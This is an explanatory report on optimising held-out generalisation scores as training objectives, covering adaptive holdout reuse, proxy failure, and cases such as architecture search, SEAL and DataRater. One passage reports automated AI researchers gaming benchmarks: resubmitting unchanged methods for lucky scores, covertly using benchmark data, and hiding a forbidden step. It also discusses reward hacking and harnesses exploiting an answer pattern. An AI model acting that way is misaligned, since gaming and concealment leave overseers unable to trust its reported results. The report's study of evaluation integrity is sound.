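# Using held-out generalisation scores as a training objective

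## What it means to optimise a held-out score

In machine learning, a held-out score measures how well a model does on examples that took no part in its training. Researchers use it to estimate generalisation, which is how well the model will do on data that nobody has collected yet. They also use the score as a target to optimise. A program can propose many versions of a model, or of the software around it, receive a held-out score for each, and build further versions on the ones that scored best. Optimising the score in this way may stop it from measuring generalisation.

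### Why researchers trust the score in ordinary use

Researchers ordinarily split labelled data at random into two parts. They train the model on the first part, adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, until it fits that data. They then run the trained model on the second part and count its mistakes. Counting mistakes on the first part would be of little use, because a model with enough weights can memorise the answers there.

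Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out why the held-out count deserves trust. Write f for the model and ℓ for the penalty on one example. The average penalty over n held-out examples is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

A held-out score estimates the expected penalty R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average penalty over an unlimited supply of examples. The estimate is sound if the examples are independent of the model, are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and are numerous enough for the law of large numbers to bring their average penalty close to R(f). If a classifier's true accuracy is 80 per cent, its score on 1,000 examples has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points.

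These conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. Some dependence between model and data is tolerable, but it widens the error bounds and requires a larger sample. This matters here because optimisation gradually makes the model less independent of the data.

### Closing the loop

Suppose a program writes training recipes for an image classifier. Each recipe specifies things such as the architecture, the learning rate and how to process the training images. A training run turns the recipe into a classifier, and a separate script measures the classifier's accuracy on 1,000 held-out images. The program receives only that number, and it uses all the numbers so far to write its next recipe. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) studies language-model agents that work this way, editing a training script and querying a held-out set for up to several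 hundred rounds.

No classifier is trained on the 1,000 images, so they are held out from each training run. But forty-nine earlier scores on those images have shaped the program's fiftieth recipe, so the fiftieth classifier is not independent of them. The program and its training runs, taken together, have used the images, though only through the scores, which carry limited information about them.

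Adaptive reuse means choosing the next candidate based on earlier scores on the same held-out set. If the program had instead written down all fifty recipes in advance, a standard correction for multiple testing would account for the risk that one of them scored well by chance. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that such corrections no longer apply once the choice of candidates depends on earlier results, and they give everyday tuning of a model's settings as a prominent example. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the arrangement as a closed feedback loop between the practitioner and the test set.

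Errors can also compound. Suppose the twelfth recipe scores two points too high by luck. The program treats the score as a real improvement and tries variations of that recipe for the next thirty runs. *Auto Research for Materials* (2026), which applies automated search to models that predict material properties, warns that a fluctuation peculiar to one split of the data can redirect many later experiments.

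Optimising a held-out score involves two loops. The inner loop trains or runs a system. The outer loop changes how that happens in order to raise the held-out score, which is called the meta-objective. In the example, the inner loop is one training run and the outer loop is the program that writes recipes.

The inner loop can be an AI agent instead of a training run, as in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The inner agent edits code for a given task and sees a public score for each attempt. A second agent, the outer loop, rewrites the inner agent's own code to raise a grade computed on private data. The inner agent never sees this grade, so it is a real test of the agent's solutions. But the outer agent sees the grade of every candidate, so the private data serve as feedback to the outer loop. Srikanth and colleagues therefore base their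 claim of generalisation on the resulting agents' performance on four outside benchmarks, which never affected which agents were kept.

### Four kinds of data

A loop of this sort calls for more than a training part and a testing part. Four roles cover the cases:

- The training set is the data to which training fits the model's weights directly.
- The search set is held-out data whose score goes back to the outer loop during optimisation.
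- The selection set is held-out data that the researcher consults once, after the search, to choose the final candidate.
- The final test set is data whose score influences no decision and which the researcher reads only at the end.

In the running example, the 1,000 images are the search set. A careful researcher would hold out another 1,000 to choose among the ten best recipes, and a third set of 1,000 to score the chosen recipe.

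*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026), a study that tries to predict people's life outcomes, explains why the third thousand is needed. If researchers choose a model by its score on a sample and then report that same score, the reported score is too optimistic. The study avoids this with nested cross-validation. It splits the data into five outer parts, chooses a modelling procedure by comparisons within four of them, measures the chosen procedure on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used for measurement. The researchers also worked on only half of their 4,242 cases and kept the other half for a single run after all modelling decisions were final.

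*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) keeps all four roles apart in an automated system that evolves solutions to data-science competitions. The system splits the labelled data 80/10/10 into training, search and selection sets, and measures the outcome on a separate test set. The agents that write solutions see their score on the search set but never its labels. Neither the agents nor the program that directs them receives the test score.

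Other groups assign the roles differently. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devise training methods to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy in language models. The agents optimise scores on several public benchmarks. Scores on a further benchmark determine which of the leading methods is tested more widely, and that method is then examined with Petri, an automated behavioural audit. Names also vary, and "validation set" can mean either a search set or a selection set.

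| Work | Training set | Search set | Selection set | Final test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | 80% of labelled data | 10%, called "search" | 10%, called "validation" | separate competition test data |
| Bertran and colleagues | training split | "validation" split | none; the search set picks the winner | "holdout" split |
| Srikanth and colleagues | none for the agent, whose language model stays fixed | private data of the selection tasks | none; the same grade picks the winner | four outside benchmarks |
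| Chen and colleagues | data the agents build or gather | three to five "hill-climbing" benchmarks | one "held-out" benchmark | Petri audits |

### The generalisation score

The outer loop has to rank its candidates, and for that it needs one number. The held-out results are many: one for each example, or one for each task if the candidates face several. The generalisation score combines them as a weighted sum,

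G = Σ wᵢ rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the reward or accuracy on held-out item i and wᵢ is the weight given to that item. Equal weights are common. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, study the automatic improvement of harnesses, the code around a language model that controls its prompts, memory, tools and search, and they score a harness by its mean reward over the tasks in the search set. Srikanth and colleagues likewise take a plain average over tasks. Unequal weights express priorities: the designer of a medical classifier might count a rare and dangerous condition ten times as heavily as a common and harmless one.

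In this report, a "reward-weighted generalisation score" is an aggregate of this kind that a process uses to weight or steer its updates, whether as a reward, a gradient or a rule for choosing which candidate to keep. The term is not an established one.

The way gains are averaged across tasks affects what the search will find. Suppose one candidate gains 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0 on three tasks, and another gains 0.6 on each. Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.6, so an outer loop that maximises the arithmetic mean ranks them equally. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product, is 0 for the first candidate and 0.6 for the second, so an outer loop that maximises it selects the second.

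For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues compute how far a method moves the score from the untrained model's (the baseline) towards a perfect one (the optimum), as the fraction (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline). They combine these fractions with a geometric mean so that a method that leaves any benchmark at or below its baseline gets zero overall, however well it does on the others. They leave general ability out of the mean and check it separately. A method that clearly damages general ability fails that check, whatever its score.

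The two means also steer a search differently when no task has a gain of zero. Suppose the gains are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Raising either the weak task to 0.2 or a strong task to 1.0 increases the arithmetic mean by 0.03. The geometric mean rises by 0.11 if the weak task improves but by less than 0.02 if a strong one does, so a search that follows it will work on the weakest task. (The geometric mean is not itself a weighted sum, but its logarithm is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the rᵢ.) However, while any task's gain is zero, the geometric mean stays at zero whatever progress the search makes on the others. When a gain is close to zero, a little measurement noise on that task can change the whole score substantially. Neither mean is correct in general, because the choice depends on whether strength on one task should make up for failure on another.

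### How the score can rise without real improvement

Sampling overfit is a gain in score that comes from the accidents of a finite search set and vanishes on a new sample from the same distribution. It can happen without anyone trying to game the score, because picking the highest scorer favours recipes that were lucky on that set. Suppose sixteen recipes all have a true accuracy of exactly 80 per cent and the program scores each on 1,000 images. If the errors are independent, the highest of the sixteen scores will be on average 1.77 standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 82.2 per cent. In practice all the recipes are scored on the same images and share some of their errors, which makes the effect smaller.

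The generalisation gap is the difference between the score on the data a process optimises against and the score on fresh data. It can be large when the optimisation uses few questions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let language models rewrite their own instructions. At each step the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small, reused set of questions, the search set. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions that the loop never used. In the pre-registered runs that always accepted the best-scoring improvement, the final score on the search set exceeded accuracy on those 600 questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 search questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

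Proxy failure is a gain in score that holds up on a new sample but does not advance the goal the score is meant to measure. If a school drills its history pupils in the question types an exam board uses most, their marks will rise. Marks will also rise on next year's paper, because the same board sets it, though the pupils may know no more history than before. Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, covers cases like this.

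Ding and colleagues found a clear example in LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions in the search set, one of the options was the same general remark, that another option is true but a stronger result is provable. That option was correct all 21 times. Three systems for improving harnesses found this pattern and wrote it into their harnesses. The final test set had the same pattern. With one of these harnesses, a small model correctly answered all 53 test questions that contained the option, but only 22 of the 71 that did not. The harness would easily pass an ordinary held-out test, although its advantage had little to do with mathematics. Ding and colleagues call this overfitting, which fits ordinary usage. But adding more questions, the remedy for overfitting to a sample, would not have exposed the problem, because questions constructed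 the same way would have had the same flaw.

The last route is leakage and tampering, where the gain comes from reaching the answers or influencing the scoring instead of doing the task. A pupil who finds the answer sheet in the teacher's bag benefits from leakage, while one who alters the mark in the register is tampering. A program can do either without intent. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe bugs in evaluation code that produced perfect scores regardless of the data, and a search that ranks candidates by score will keep such a bug and build on it. The common term "reward hacking" means raising a measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. It includes tampering and much of proxy failure.

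All of these routes can appear in one project. While monitoring their automated researchers, Chen and colleagues caught some resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, which is deliberate sampling overfit. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, which leads quickly to proxy failure. Others secretly used benchmark data, which is leakage.

A fresh sample from the same distribution is the usual check, and a short piece of bookkeeping shows how far it reaches:

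gain on the search set = (gain on the search set − gain on the fresh sample) + gain on the fresh sample.

The bracket isolates sampling overfit, apart from noise in the fresh sample. The last term still mixes gains that serve the goal with gains that do not, and more examples of the same kind cannot separate them. Freiesleben and Zezulka reach the same limit through measurement theory. Their three conditions support a conclusion about expected performance on the distribution behind the benchmark, but a conclusion about image classification in general, drawn from one image benchmark, needs further assumptions and its own evidence. Leakage can appear in either term. Memorised answers fall in the bracket because they are useless on new questions, whereas a corrupted scoring script affects the last term because it reports the same false success on any sample it marks.

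### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical theory can bound how wrong a held-out score could become, given assumptions about how the data arose and how much information flows back to the search. The bounds hold for every search that meets those assumptions, including an adversarial one. Dwork and colleagues, for example, give a procedure for answering many adaptively chosen queries to one held-out set while provably preventing overfitting to it. Such results do not measure how wrong the score becomes under the searches people run. They also take performance on the sampled distribution as the truth, so they do not cover proxy failure.

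Retrospective studies take benchmarks that a research community has reused for years and compare the old scores with scores on fresh data. Bertran and colleagues, summarising these studies, report that gains on the old benchmarks have largely carried over to fresh data. Such studies examine real practice on a scale too large for an experiment. But the investigators cannot control the conditions or rerun those years with less feedback, and they observe mainly human researchers, who try far fewer things per day than a program does.

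A controlled experiment changes one feature of the loop and measures the effect, as Hu and Tang did with the size of the search set. It can therefore identify causes for the models, tasks and search lengths it covers, but its design affects how well it can separate them. For example, when Hambardzumyan and colleagues replaced their evaluation procedure with one in which agents report their own scores, they changed both who computes the score and whether the data split stays fixed, so the overall difference cannot be attributed to either change alone.

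Case reports describe one or a few runs of a working system, often at a scale close to real use. Srikanth and colleagues' main run lasted eight days and went through 100 versions of the agent, and they also completed two other runs. A report like this can show that an agent improves on outside benchmarks after such a search, or that an automated researcher hides a forbidden step. It is weak evidence of how often these things happen, and its headline figure may have been selected from many results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this about their comparison with human researchers, in which the automated side's score is the best of roughly 150 noisy ones.

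## Experiments that train models on held-out scores

To train on a held-out score, the outer loop needs a way to turn the score into new values for some set of parameters. Researchers have used the score as a reward, so that a system becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. They have also differentiated the held-out loss through the training process, which shows how a small change to the training would have altered the result. One group has trained a second model to predict generalisation, then optimised the prediction instead of the measured score. These methods differ in how much compute they need and in how much information about the held-out data reaches the parameters.

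### The score as a reward

Suppose a system proposes candidates at random, and its parameters φ determine the probability p(a) that it proposes candidate a. A candidate might be a network architecture or a batch of training text. Each candidate has a generalisation score G(a), and the outer loop tries to maximise the expected score

J(φ) = Σₐ p(a) G(a).

The score usually comes from counting correct answers after a training run, so there is no derivative of G to follow. None is needed, because φ affects J only through the probabilities. The derivative of p(a) equals p(a) times the derivative of log p(a), which gives

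∇J = Σₐ p(a) G(a) ∇log p(a) = E[G(a) ∇log p(a)].

The outer loop can estimate this expectation by sampling m candidates, scoring them and averaging. The result is the policy-gradient rule. In practice researchers subtract a baseline b, often a running average of earlier scores:

∇J ≈ (1/m) Σₖ (Gₖ − b) ∇log p(aₖ).

The baseline makes the gradient estimate much less noisy without changing its expected value. The expected value stays the same because probabilities sum to one, which makes the average of ∇log p(a) zero. Suppose three candidates score 0.70, 0.74 and 0.66. Without a baseline, the update pushes towards all three. With b = 0.70, it makes the candidate at 0.74 more likely and the one at 0.66 less likely, and the one at 0.70 contributes nothing.

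A related rule has the system imitate its own candidates, with more weight on the better ones. Each candidate gets the weight

wₖ = exp(Gₖ/β) / Σⱼ exp(Gⱼ/β),

and the system then trains on the weighted candidates as if they were ordinary examples. The exponential has a justification. Suppose we look for a new distribution q that maximises the expected score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The answer is q(a) ∝ p(a) exp(G(a)/β). The candidates already come from p, so weighting them by exp(G/β) makes them stand in for a sample from q. A large β gives nearly equal weights, and as β approaches zero all the weight goes to the best candidate.

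With β = 0.04, dividing the three scores by β gives 17.5, 18.5 and 16.5. Their exponentials are in the ratio 1 : 2.72 : 0.37, so the weights are about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The second candidate scored four percentage points higher than the first and gets nearly three times the weight.

That may be more than the evidence supports. If the scores come from 200 held-out items and the true accuracies are near 0.70, each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 0.032. The difference between two scores with independent errors has a standard error of about 0.046, which is larger than the lead of 0.04. Two equally good candidates would differ by at least 0.04 about 38 per cent of the time, so the update may well be rewarding luck. Scoring both candidates on the same items usually reduces the error in the difference. Raising β to 0.12 would flatten the weights to 0.32, 0.45 and 0.23,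 but it would also slow learning when the lead is real.

When the search set is fixed, candidates that score well by luck in one round keep their advantage in the next, and the updates accumulate in their direction. Using new items every round removes this advantage.

### Searching for network architectures

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used the policy-gradient rule to design neural networks. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) credits it with starting the modern revival of automatic architecture design.

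A small recurrent network, the controller, produced each architecture as a sequence of choices, such as the height, width and number of filters in one layer, then the same for the next layer. A network with that architecture then trained from scratch for 50 passes through 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network's score on another 5,000 images, the search set, went back to the controller.

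The reward was the cube of the best accuracy on the search set over the last five passes. Cubing gives more weight to differences between high accuracies. Going from 0.50 to 0.55 raises the reward by 0.041, whereas going from 0.90 to 0.95 raises it by 0.128.

After the search had tried 12,800 architectures, Zoph and Le took the one with the highest accuracy on the search set, tuned its learning rate and a few other settings, trained it fully and measured its error on the test images. Three versions of the search, which allowed the controller different choices, gave test errors of 5.50, 6.01 and 4.47 per cent. They then added 40 filters to every layer of the last design by hand, which reduced the error to 3.65 per cent. DenseNet, a comparable human-designed network, had an error of 3.74 per cent, and a newer variant of it had 3.46. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so an error rate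 near 3.65 per cent has a standard error of about 0.19 points. The 0.09-point lead over DenseNet is therefore too small to show which design is better, but the results do support the conclusion that a search starting from nothing came close to the best human work.

Zoph and Le say that they computed test performance only once, for the network with the best held-out result. That can be true of each search separately, but they also report test errors for several versions, and they give the error for one design after connecting every layer to every other (5.56 per cent) and after removing all such skip connections (7.97 per cent). The controller received none of these results, but the researchers could see them and may have taken them into account when deciding which version to develop further.

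A second experiment offers a cleaner check. The controller designed a recurrent cell, the repeating unit of a network that reads text, to predict words in the Penn Treebank corpus. The reward was inversely proportional to the square of the perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. The best cell reached a test perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier model. Zoph and Le then put the cell into an English–German translation system whose settings Google engineers had tuned for the standard cell. Translation quality rose by 0.5 BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations. The gain was small, but the controller had received no feedback from translation data, so the search could not have fitted chance patterns in that data.

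The controller, trained with policy gradient, found a better best model than random search over the same space of cells, and its top models were also better on average. The gain therefore came partly from the reward, not only from trying many designs.

*Neural Architecture Search* reports using 800 graphics processors for two weeks, or about 11,200 processor-days. Almost all of that computation went into scoring, since every score required a new training run. A later method, ENAS, reduced the computation by letting candidate architectures share weights instead of training each from scratch. As a result, its scores only estimate how well each architecture would do if it were trained alone.

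### Rewarding a model for the training data it writes

In architecture search, the controller is separate from the networks it designs, but *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model in both roles. The system, SEAL, gives the model a passage and prompts it to write a "self-edit", which in the main experiment is a list of statements that follow from the passage. The model then trains on the passage and the list, and answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Its accuracy on these questions is the reward for writing the list. The inner loop is the short training run on the list, and the outer loop trains the model to write lists that lead to higher accuracy.

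The same model writes the lists and learns from them, so the reward for a given list changes as the model changes. A list that helped an earlier version may not help the current one. Zweiger and colleagues therefore score new lists with the current model in each round. When they compute the gradient, they treat the reward as a constant, although it depends on the model's weights.

The first attempts used PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, but training was unstable. The final method is simpler. It discards the unsuccessful self-edits and trains the model to imitate the rest. This is still a policy gradient with rewards of 0 and 1, because a self-edit with reward 0 adds nothing to the gradient and one with reward 1 adds exactly the gradient of ordinary imitation.

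In the passage experiment, the model wrote five lists per passage, and only the best of the five earned a reward of 1. Exponential weighting does the same as β approaches zero, so the update ignores how far the best list scored above the others. The evaluation passages have about five questions each. If the passages used for feedback are similar, a single question could often separate the best list from the second best. Zweiger and colleagues averaged each list's score over three training runs, which reduces the noise from training but not the noise from which questions happened to be written.

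The passages came from SQuAD, a collection of encyclopedia paragraphs with questions. Feedback came from 50 passages in each of two rounds, all from SQuAD's training portion. The questions on these passages served as the search set, although SQuAD labels them as training data. The final check used 200 passages and 974 questions from SQuAD's separate evaluation portion. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion parameters.

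| Training material for each passage | Accuracy, one passage at a time | Accuracy, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and lists by the model before reward training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and lists by the model after reward training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Reward training added 7.3 points in the one-passage setting it was designed for. It added 2.8 points when the model had to absorb all 200 passages in one run, a setting in which it had received no feedback. The 0.7-point lead over GPT-4.1 in the one-passage setting is smaller than the standard error, which is about 1.6 points for an accuracy near 47 per cent on 974 questions, so this result does not show that either is better.

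Zweiger and colleagues did not use the evaluation passages in the reward, and they state that these passages do not overlap with the feedback passages, though some topics recur. The one gap in the separation is that they do not specify which data they used to choose among the learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes they tried for the inner loop.

The lists tended to be longer after reward training, so Zweiger and colleagues tried asking the untrained model for "a long list of implications". Adding the word "long" raised accuracy from 39.7 to 49.3 per cent, a larger gain than two rounds of reward training produced with the original prompt. Asking the model to rewrite the passage in several ways gave 49.4 per cent. Reward training still improved accuracy with each of the five prompts tested, by between 2.5 and 11.4 points, and the best combination reached 55.6 per cent. The outer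 loop therefore found improvements that carried over to new passages, but changing the prompt could achieve at least some of them with far less compute.

The second experiment used puzzles from ARC, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Here a self-edit specifies how to create more examples (by rotating or reflecting the existing ones, say), the learning rate and the number of passes. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on 11 puzzles and tested it on 8 others, with 5 self-edits for each. After reward training, 29 of the 40 self-edits (72.5 per cent) led to a correct answer, against 20 per cent before. However, the researchers had selected only puzzles that the model could solve with a good configuration, and a configuration designed by people solved all 8. The experiment shows that the model learned to pick workable settings, but it provides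 little evidence about the model's ability on ARC in general.

The reward also didn't measure whether the model retained earlier passages, so training did nothing to prevent forgetting. As the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. Zweiger and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for losing earlier knowledge.

One round on the passages required 750 short training runs (50 passages, 5 lists, 3 repeats) and took about six hours on two H100 processors. This is far less compute than Zoph and Le's search used, because each run adjusts a small add-on to an existing model and lasts under a minute. It is still far more than most rewards for language models require, since those need only a single pass through a model or a check of the answer's text.

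A successor, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), reproduces the SEAL loop with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. It defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system intends to modify itself to do better at a task. This could include gathering data or rewriting the software around the model. In practice, it covers only the same case as SEAL, where the model produces training data and settings and a fixed procedure applies them.

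### Differentiating through a training step

A reward shows how well a candidate did but not which part of it to change. If the held-out measure is a smooth loss instead of a count of correct answers, calculus can supply that. Let training example i have loss fᵢ(θ) and weight wᵢ, where θ stands for the model's parameters. One step of gradient descent with learning rate α gives

θ′ = θ − α Σᵢ wᵢ ∇fᵢ(θ).

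Write L for the loss on the held-out data. The weight wᵢ affects L only by changing where the step ends, and it moves θ′ at the rate −α∇fᵢ(θ). By the chain rule,

∂L(θ′)/∂wᵢ = −α ∇L(θ′) · ∇fᵢ(θ).

The derivative of the held-out loss with respect to an example's weight is minus the learning rate times the dot product of the held-out gradient and the example's own gradient. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that reduces the example's loss also reduces the held-out loss, so giving the example more weight helps. More weight raises the held-out loss if the gradients point in opposing directions.

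Suppose a model has two parameters, a learning rate of 0.1 and a held-out gradient of (2, 1). Example A's gradient is (1, 1) and example B's is (1, −4). Their dot products with the held-out gradient are 3 and −2, so the derivative of the held-out loss with respect to each example's weight is −0.3 for A and +0.2 for B. With weights of one half each, the step moves the parameters by (−0.1, +0.15) and the held-out loss falls by roughly 0.05. With all the weight on A, the step is (−0.1, −0.1) and the loss falls by roughly 0.3. The arithmetic is the same whether B is mislabelled or is a correct example of something that the held-out data happen not to contain.

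*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) turns this into a training method for data with wrong labels or very uneven classes. A small set of correctly labelled data provides the held-out gradient. For each batch, the method starts every weight at zero, computes the derivative for each example, gives harmful examples a weight of zero and scales the remaining weights to sum to one. In the case above, A would get a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0. The model then takes its real step with these weights. The method takes roughly three times as long as ordinary training.

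With a batch of 100 examples, each evaluation on the clean set gives 100 derivatives, whereas a reward would give one number. This makes the method efficient but also ties the model more closely to that particular set. Ren and colleagues prove that the loss on the clean set never rises from one step to the next if the loss is smooth, the learning rate is small enough and each step uses the whole clean set. This guarantee applies only to the clean set, so it takes experiments to find out how the model does on fresh data.

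Ren and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent of the training labels replaced. When the wrong labels were spread over all classes, ordinary training reached 67.97 per cent accuracy on the test images, and reweighting the training examples using 1,000 clean images reached 86.92 per cent. Most of this gain did not require the clean images, since a control that gave the examples random weights reached 86.06 per cent without them. They suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser, hindering the model from memorising individual labels. The held-out gradient contributed more on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. There, reweighting with clean images reached 61.34 per cent, compared with 58.01 per cent for random weights.

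The control, which used random weights, did much worse when all the wrong labels pointed to a single class. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then 69.51 per cent, while reweighting with only ten clean images per class reached 86.73 per cent, so the direction of the held-out gradient clearly mattered here. But a simpler method, which stopped ordinary training early and then trained briefly on the same hundred clean images, reached 85.19 per cent.

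Shrinking the search set to 15 clean images lowered accuracy by only about two points, and enlarging it beyond 100 images brought no further gain. Ren and colleagues conclude that the clean data act more as a regulariser than as material to learn from. When none of the training labels were wrong, reweighting did slightly worse than ordinary training. They attribute this to biases in the small clean sample, which makes it a mild form of sampling overfit.

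The clean images were not strictly held out, since the method also allows them in the training data. Ren and colleagues set aside another 5,000 images, with the same noise in their labels, to monitor progress and tune the rival methods. They report test accuracy averaged over five random splits, and their procedure does not require the test images before that evaluation.

### Learning which text to discard

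Ren and colleagues compute a weight for each example and discard it after the step. In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) train a second model to produce the weights, so that it can rate text it has never seen. This model, the DataRater, has 50 million parameters and outputs a rating for each piece of text. Within each batch, the weights are proportional to the exponential of the ratings and sum to one. Raising the weight of one text therefore lowers the weights of the others, and a rating tends to rise only if the text helps more than the weighted average of its batch.

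The researchers train the language model for two steps on the weighted text, measure its loss on other text and backpropagate that loss through both steps to the DataRater's parameters. They tried up to eight steps and found little difference. A full training run has tens of thousands of steps, so two can show only a text's immediate benefit. To make the ratings less dependent on one moment in training, they average the updates over eight language models of 400 million parameters each and periodically restart those models.

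The DataRater's feedback came from held-out text in the same training collection. This keeps the objective simple, since the DataRater learns what helps a model predict more text of the same kind. After training the DataRater, the researchers use it to remove the lowest-rated part of each batch, and they train new language models from scratch on the rest.

Calian and colleagues tested the DataRater on three collections of web and other text. Filtering helped most on the Pile, the least cleaned of the three. The best filter removed 75 per cent of the Pile, half of an uncleaned version of the web collection C4, and a tenth of the cleaned version. The lowest ratings went to text such as garbled encodings, errors from scanned documents, tables of numbers and private security keys, and to text in languages other than English, which make up under 3 per cent of the Pile. Some readers may want to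 keep the other languages even if they agree that garbled text is worthless. Calian and colleagues warn that a DataRater can amplify whatever biases its held-out data contain.

Filtering improved results in 73 of 84 comparisons, which covered four model sizes from 50 million to one billion parameters, three collections and seven measures. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, filtering the Pile raised the largest model's score from 41.47 to 46.15 per cent, while filtering cleaned C4 raised it only from 50.32 to 50.81 per cent. Filtering cleaned C4 improved all four models on C4's own validation text, because the DataRater had learned which training text helps a model predict C4. On Wikipedia text, the loss was unchanged for the two smaller models and slightly worse for the two larger ones.

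Calian and colleagues used six of the seven reported measures to choose settings, so the final check was not fully independent. They chose how much text to discard by the loss on each collection's validation text. They chose the size of the inner models and the DataRater's stopping point mainly by average performance on Wikipedia and four question-answering tests. That average leaves out the seventh measure, a set of school science questions called ARC Easy. Filtering improved 11 of the 12 comparisons on ARC Easy, a slightly higher share than across all seven measures. Choosing settings on reported measures probably explains little of the gain, because they made few choices and reported many comparisons.

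Training the DataRater took 58.4 per cent as much computation as training a single billion-parameter model. In the best case, a billion-parameter model trained on filtered text matched one trained on unfiltered text with 46.6 per cent less computation. That figure includes the computation used for filtering but not for training the DataRater, so even in the best case the method saves computation overall only if the DataRater is used for at least two models. Calian and colleagues expect to use it for many models, some of them much larger. Ratings learned with 400-million-parameter models still worked at one billion parameters, which gives some support to that plan. They leave open whether differentiating through full training steps remains practical beyond that scale.

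### Predicting generalisation from the weights

All the methods so far repeatedly measure performance on held-out data. A predictor could replace these measurements if generalisation left a recognisable trace in a model's weights. In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by acting in an environment and collecting rewards. They used two games that generate levels from random seeds: Minigrid, where an agent crosses a small maze, and Coinrun, where it jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. Minigrid has far fewer possible levels than Coinrun, so the researchers added slight random noise to the Minigrid agents' observations to ensure that the test levels were new to them.

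For Coinrun, the researchers trained 3,000 agents on 20 levels each, then ran every agent on 500 levels that were not in its training set. An agent's generalisation score was its average reward on those 500 levels. The researchers summarised each agent's weights with simple statistics for every layer, such as the variance and certain percentiles, and trained a small network to predict the score from these statistics. On held-out agents, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.885 in Minigrid and 0.568 in Coinrun. The Coinrun predictions therefore account for about a third of the variation in scores among agents.

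They then added the predictor to the loss of PPO, a standard algorithm for training such agents:

total loss = PPO loss − c Ĝ(θ).

Here Ĝ(θ) is the predicted generalisation score for the agent's current weights, and c sets how much it affects the loss. The term is a smooth function of the weights, so training can follow its gradient without running any unseen levels. Moulin and colleagues freeze the predictor during this training. Otherwise the optimiser could reduce the loss by making the predictor output higher scores.

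Freezing the predictor prevents only one of the two ways to raise Ĝ without generalising better. The optimiser can still move the agent's weights to places where the predictor is wrong. The predictor learned from agents trained with ordinary PPO, and a correlation among those agents may not hold once the optimiser targets the statistics behind it. For example, if agents that generalise well tend to have a larger variance in their last layer because they have learned more, an update that only increased the variance would raise Ĝ without teaching the agent anything. Finding out whether this happens requires running the agents.

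In each of two games, Moulin and colleagues trained 30 agents with standard PPO and 30 with a modified version, each for one million steps, and regularly measured their performance on 1,000 unseen levels. The seeds differed from those used to build the predictor. In both games, the modified version's average score stayed above that of standard PPO throughout training. They report the results as curves, without a table of values. Scores were low, and the Minigrid plot extends only to about 0.12 out of a maximum reward of 1.

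They tried values of c between 0 and 2 and chose 0.5 because it improved generalisation most, but they do not say which levels they used to compare the values. If they used the final levels, part of the advantage would come from selecting the best of several results.

Using the predictor takes little compute, but building it meant training 3,000 Coinrun agents for 150,000 steps each, or 450 million steps in total. That is 450 times the length of the run that produces one improved agent, and it excludes the tests on unseen levels. Moulin and colleagues compare their method only with standard PPO on the same training levels. An agent trained on more levels, with some of the compute used to build the predictor, would be a stronger baseline.

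## Statistical theory of reusing a held-out set

Theorists have calculated how large the error in a held-out score can get when the candidates are fixed in advance and when they depend on earlier scores (adaptive reuse). They have also designed ways to release scores that keep this error small.

### Candidates fixed in advance

Take one classifier, chosen without any use of the n held-out examples. As before, R̂ is its average penalty on those examples and R is its expected penalty on new ones. If a mistake costs 1 and a correct answer costs 0, both are error rates. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that they differ by more than ε:

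P(|R̂ − R| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The inequality holds for any classifier, provided that the examples are independent and the penalties lie between 0 and 1.

Now take k classifiers. The probability that at least one of the k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most the sum of the k separate probabilities. This step is the union bound, and it works however closely the classifiers resemble each other. It gives

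P(some score is wrong by more than ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2nε²).

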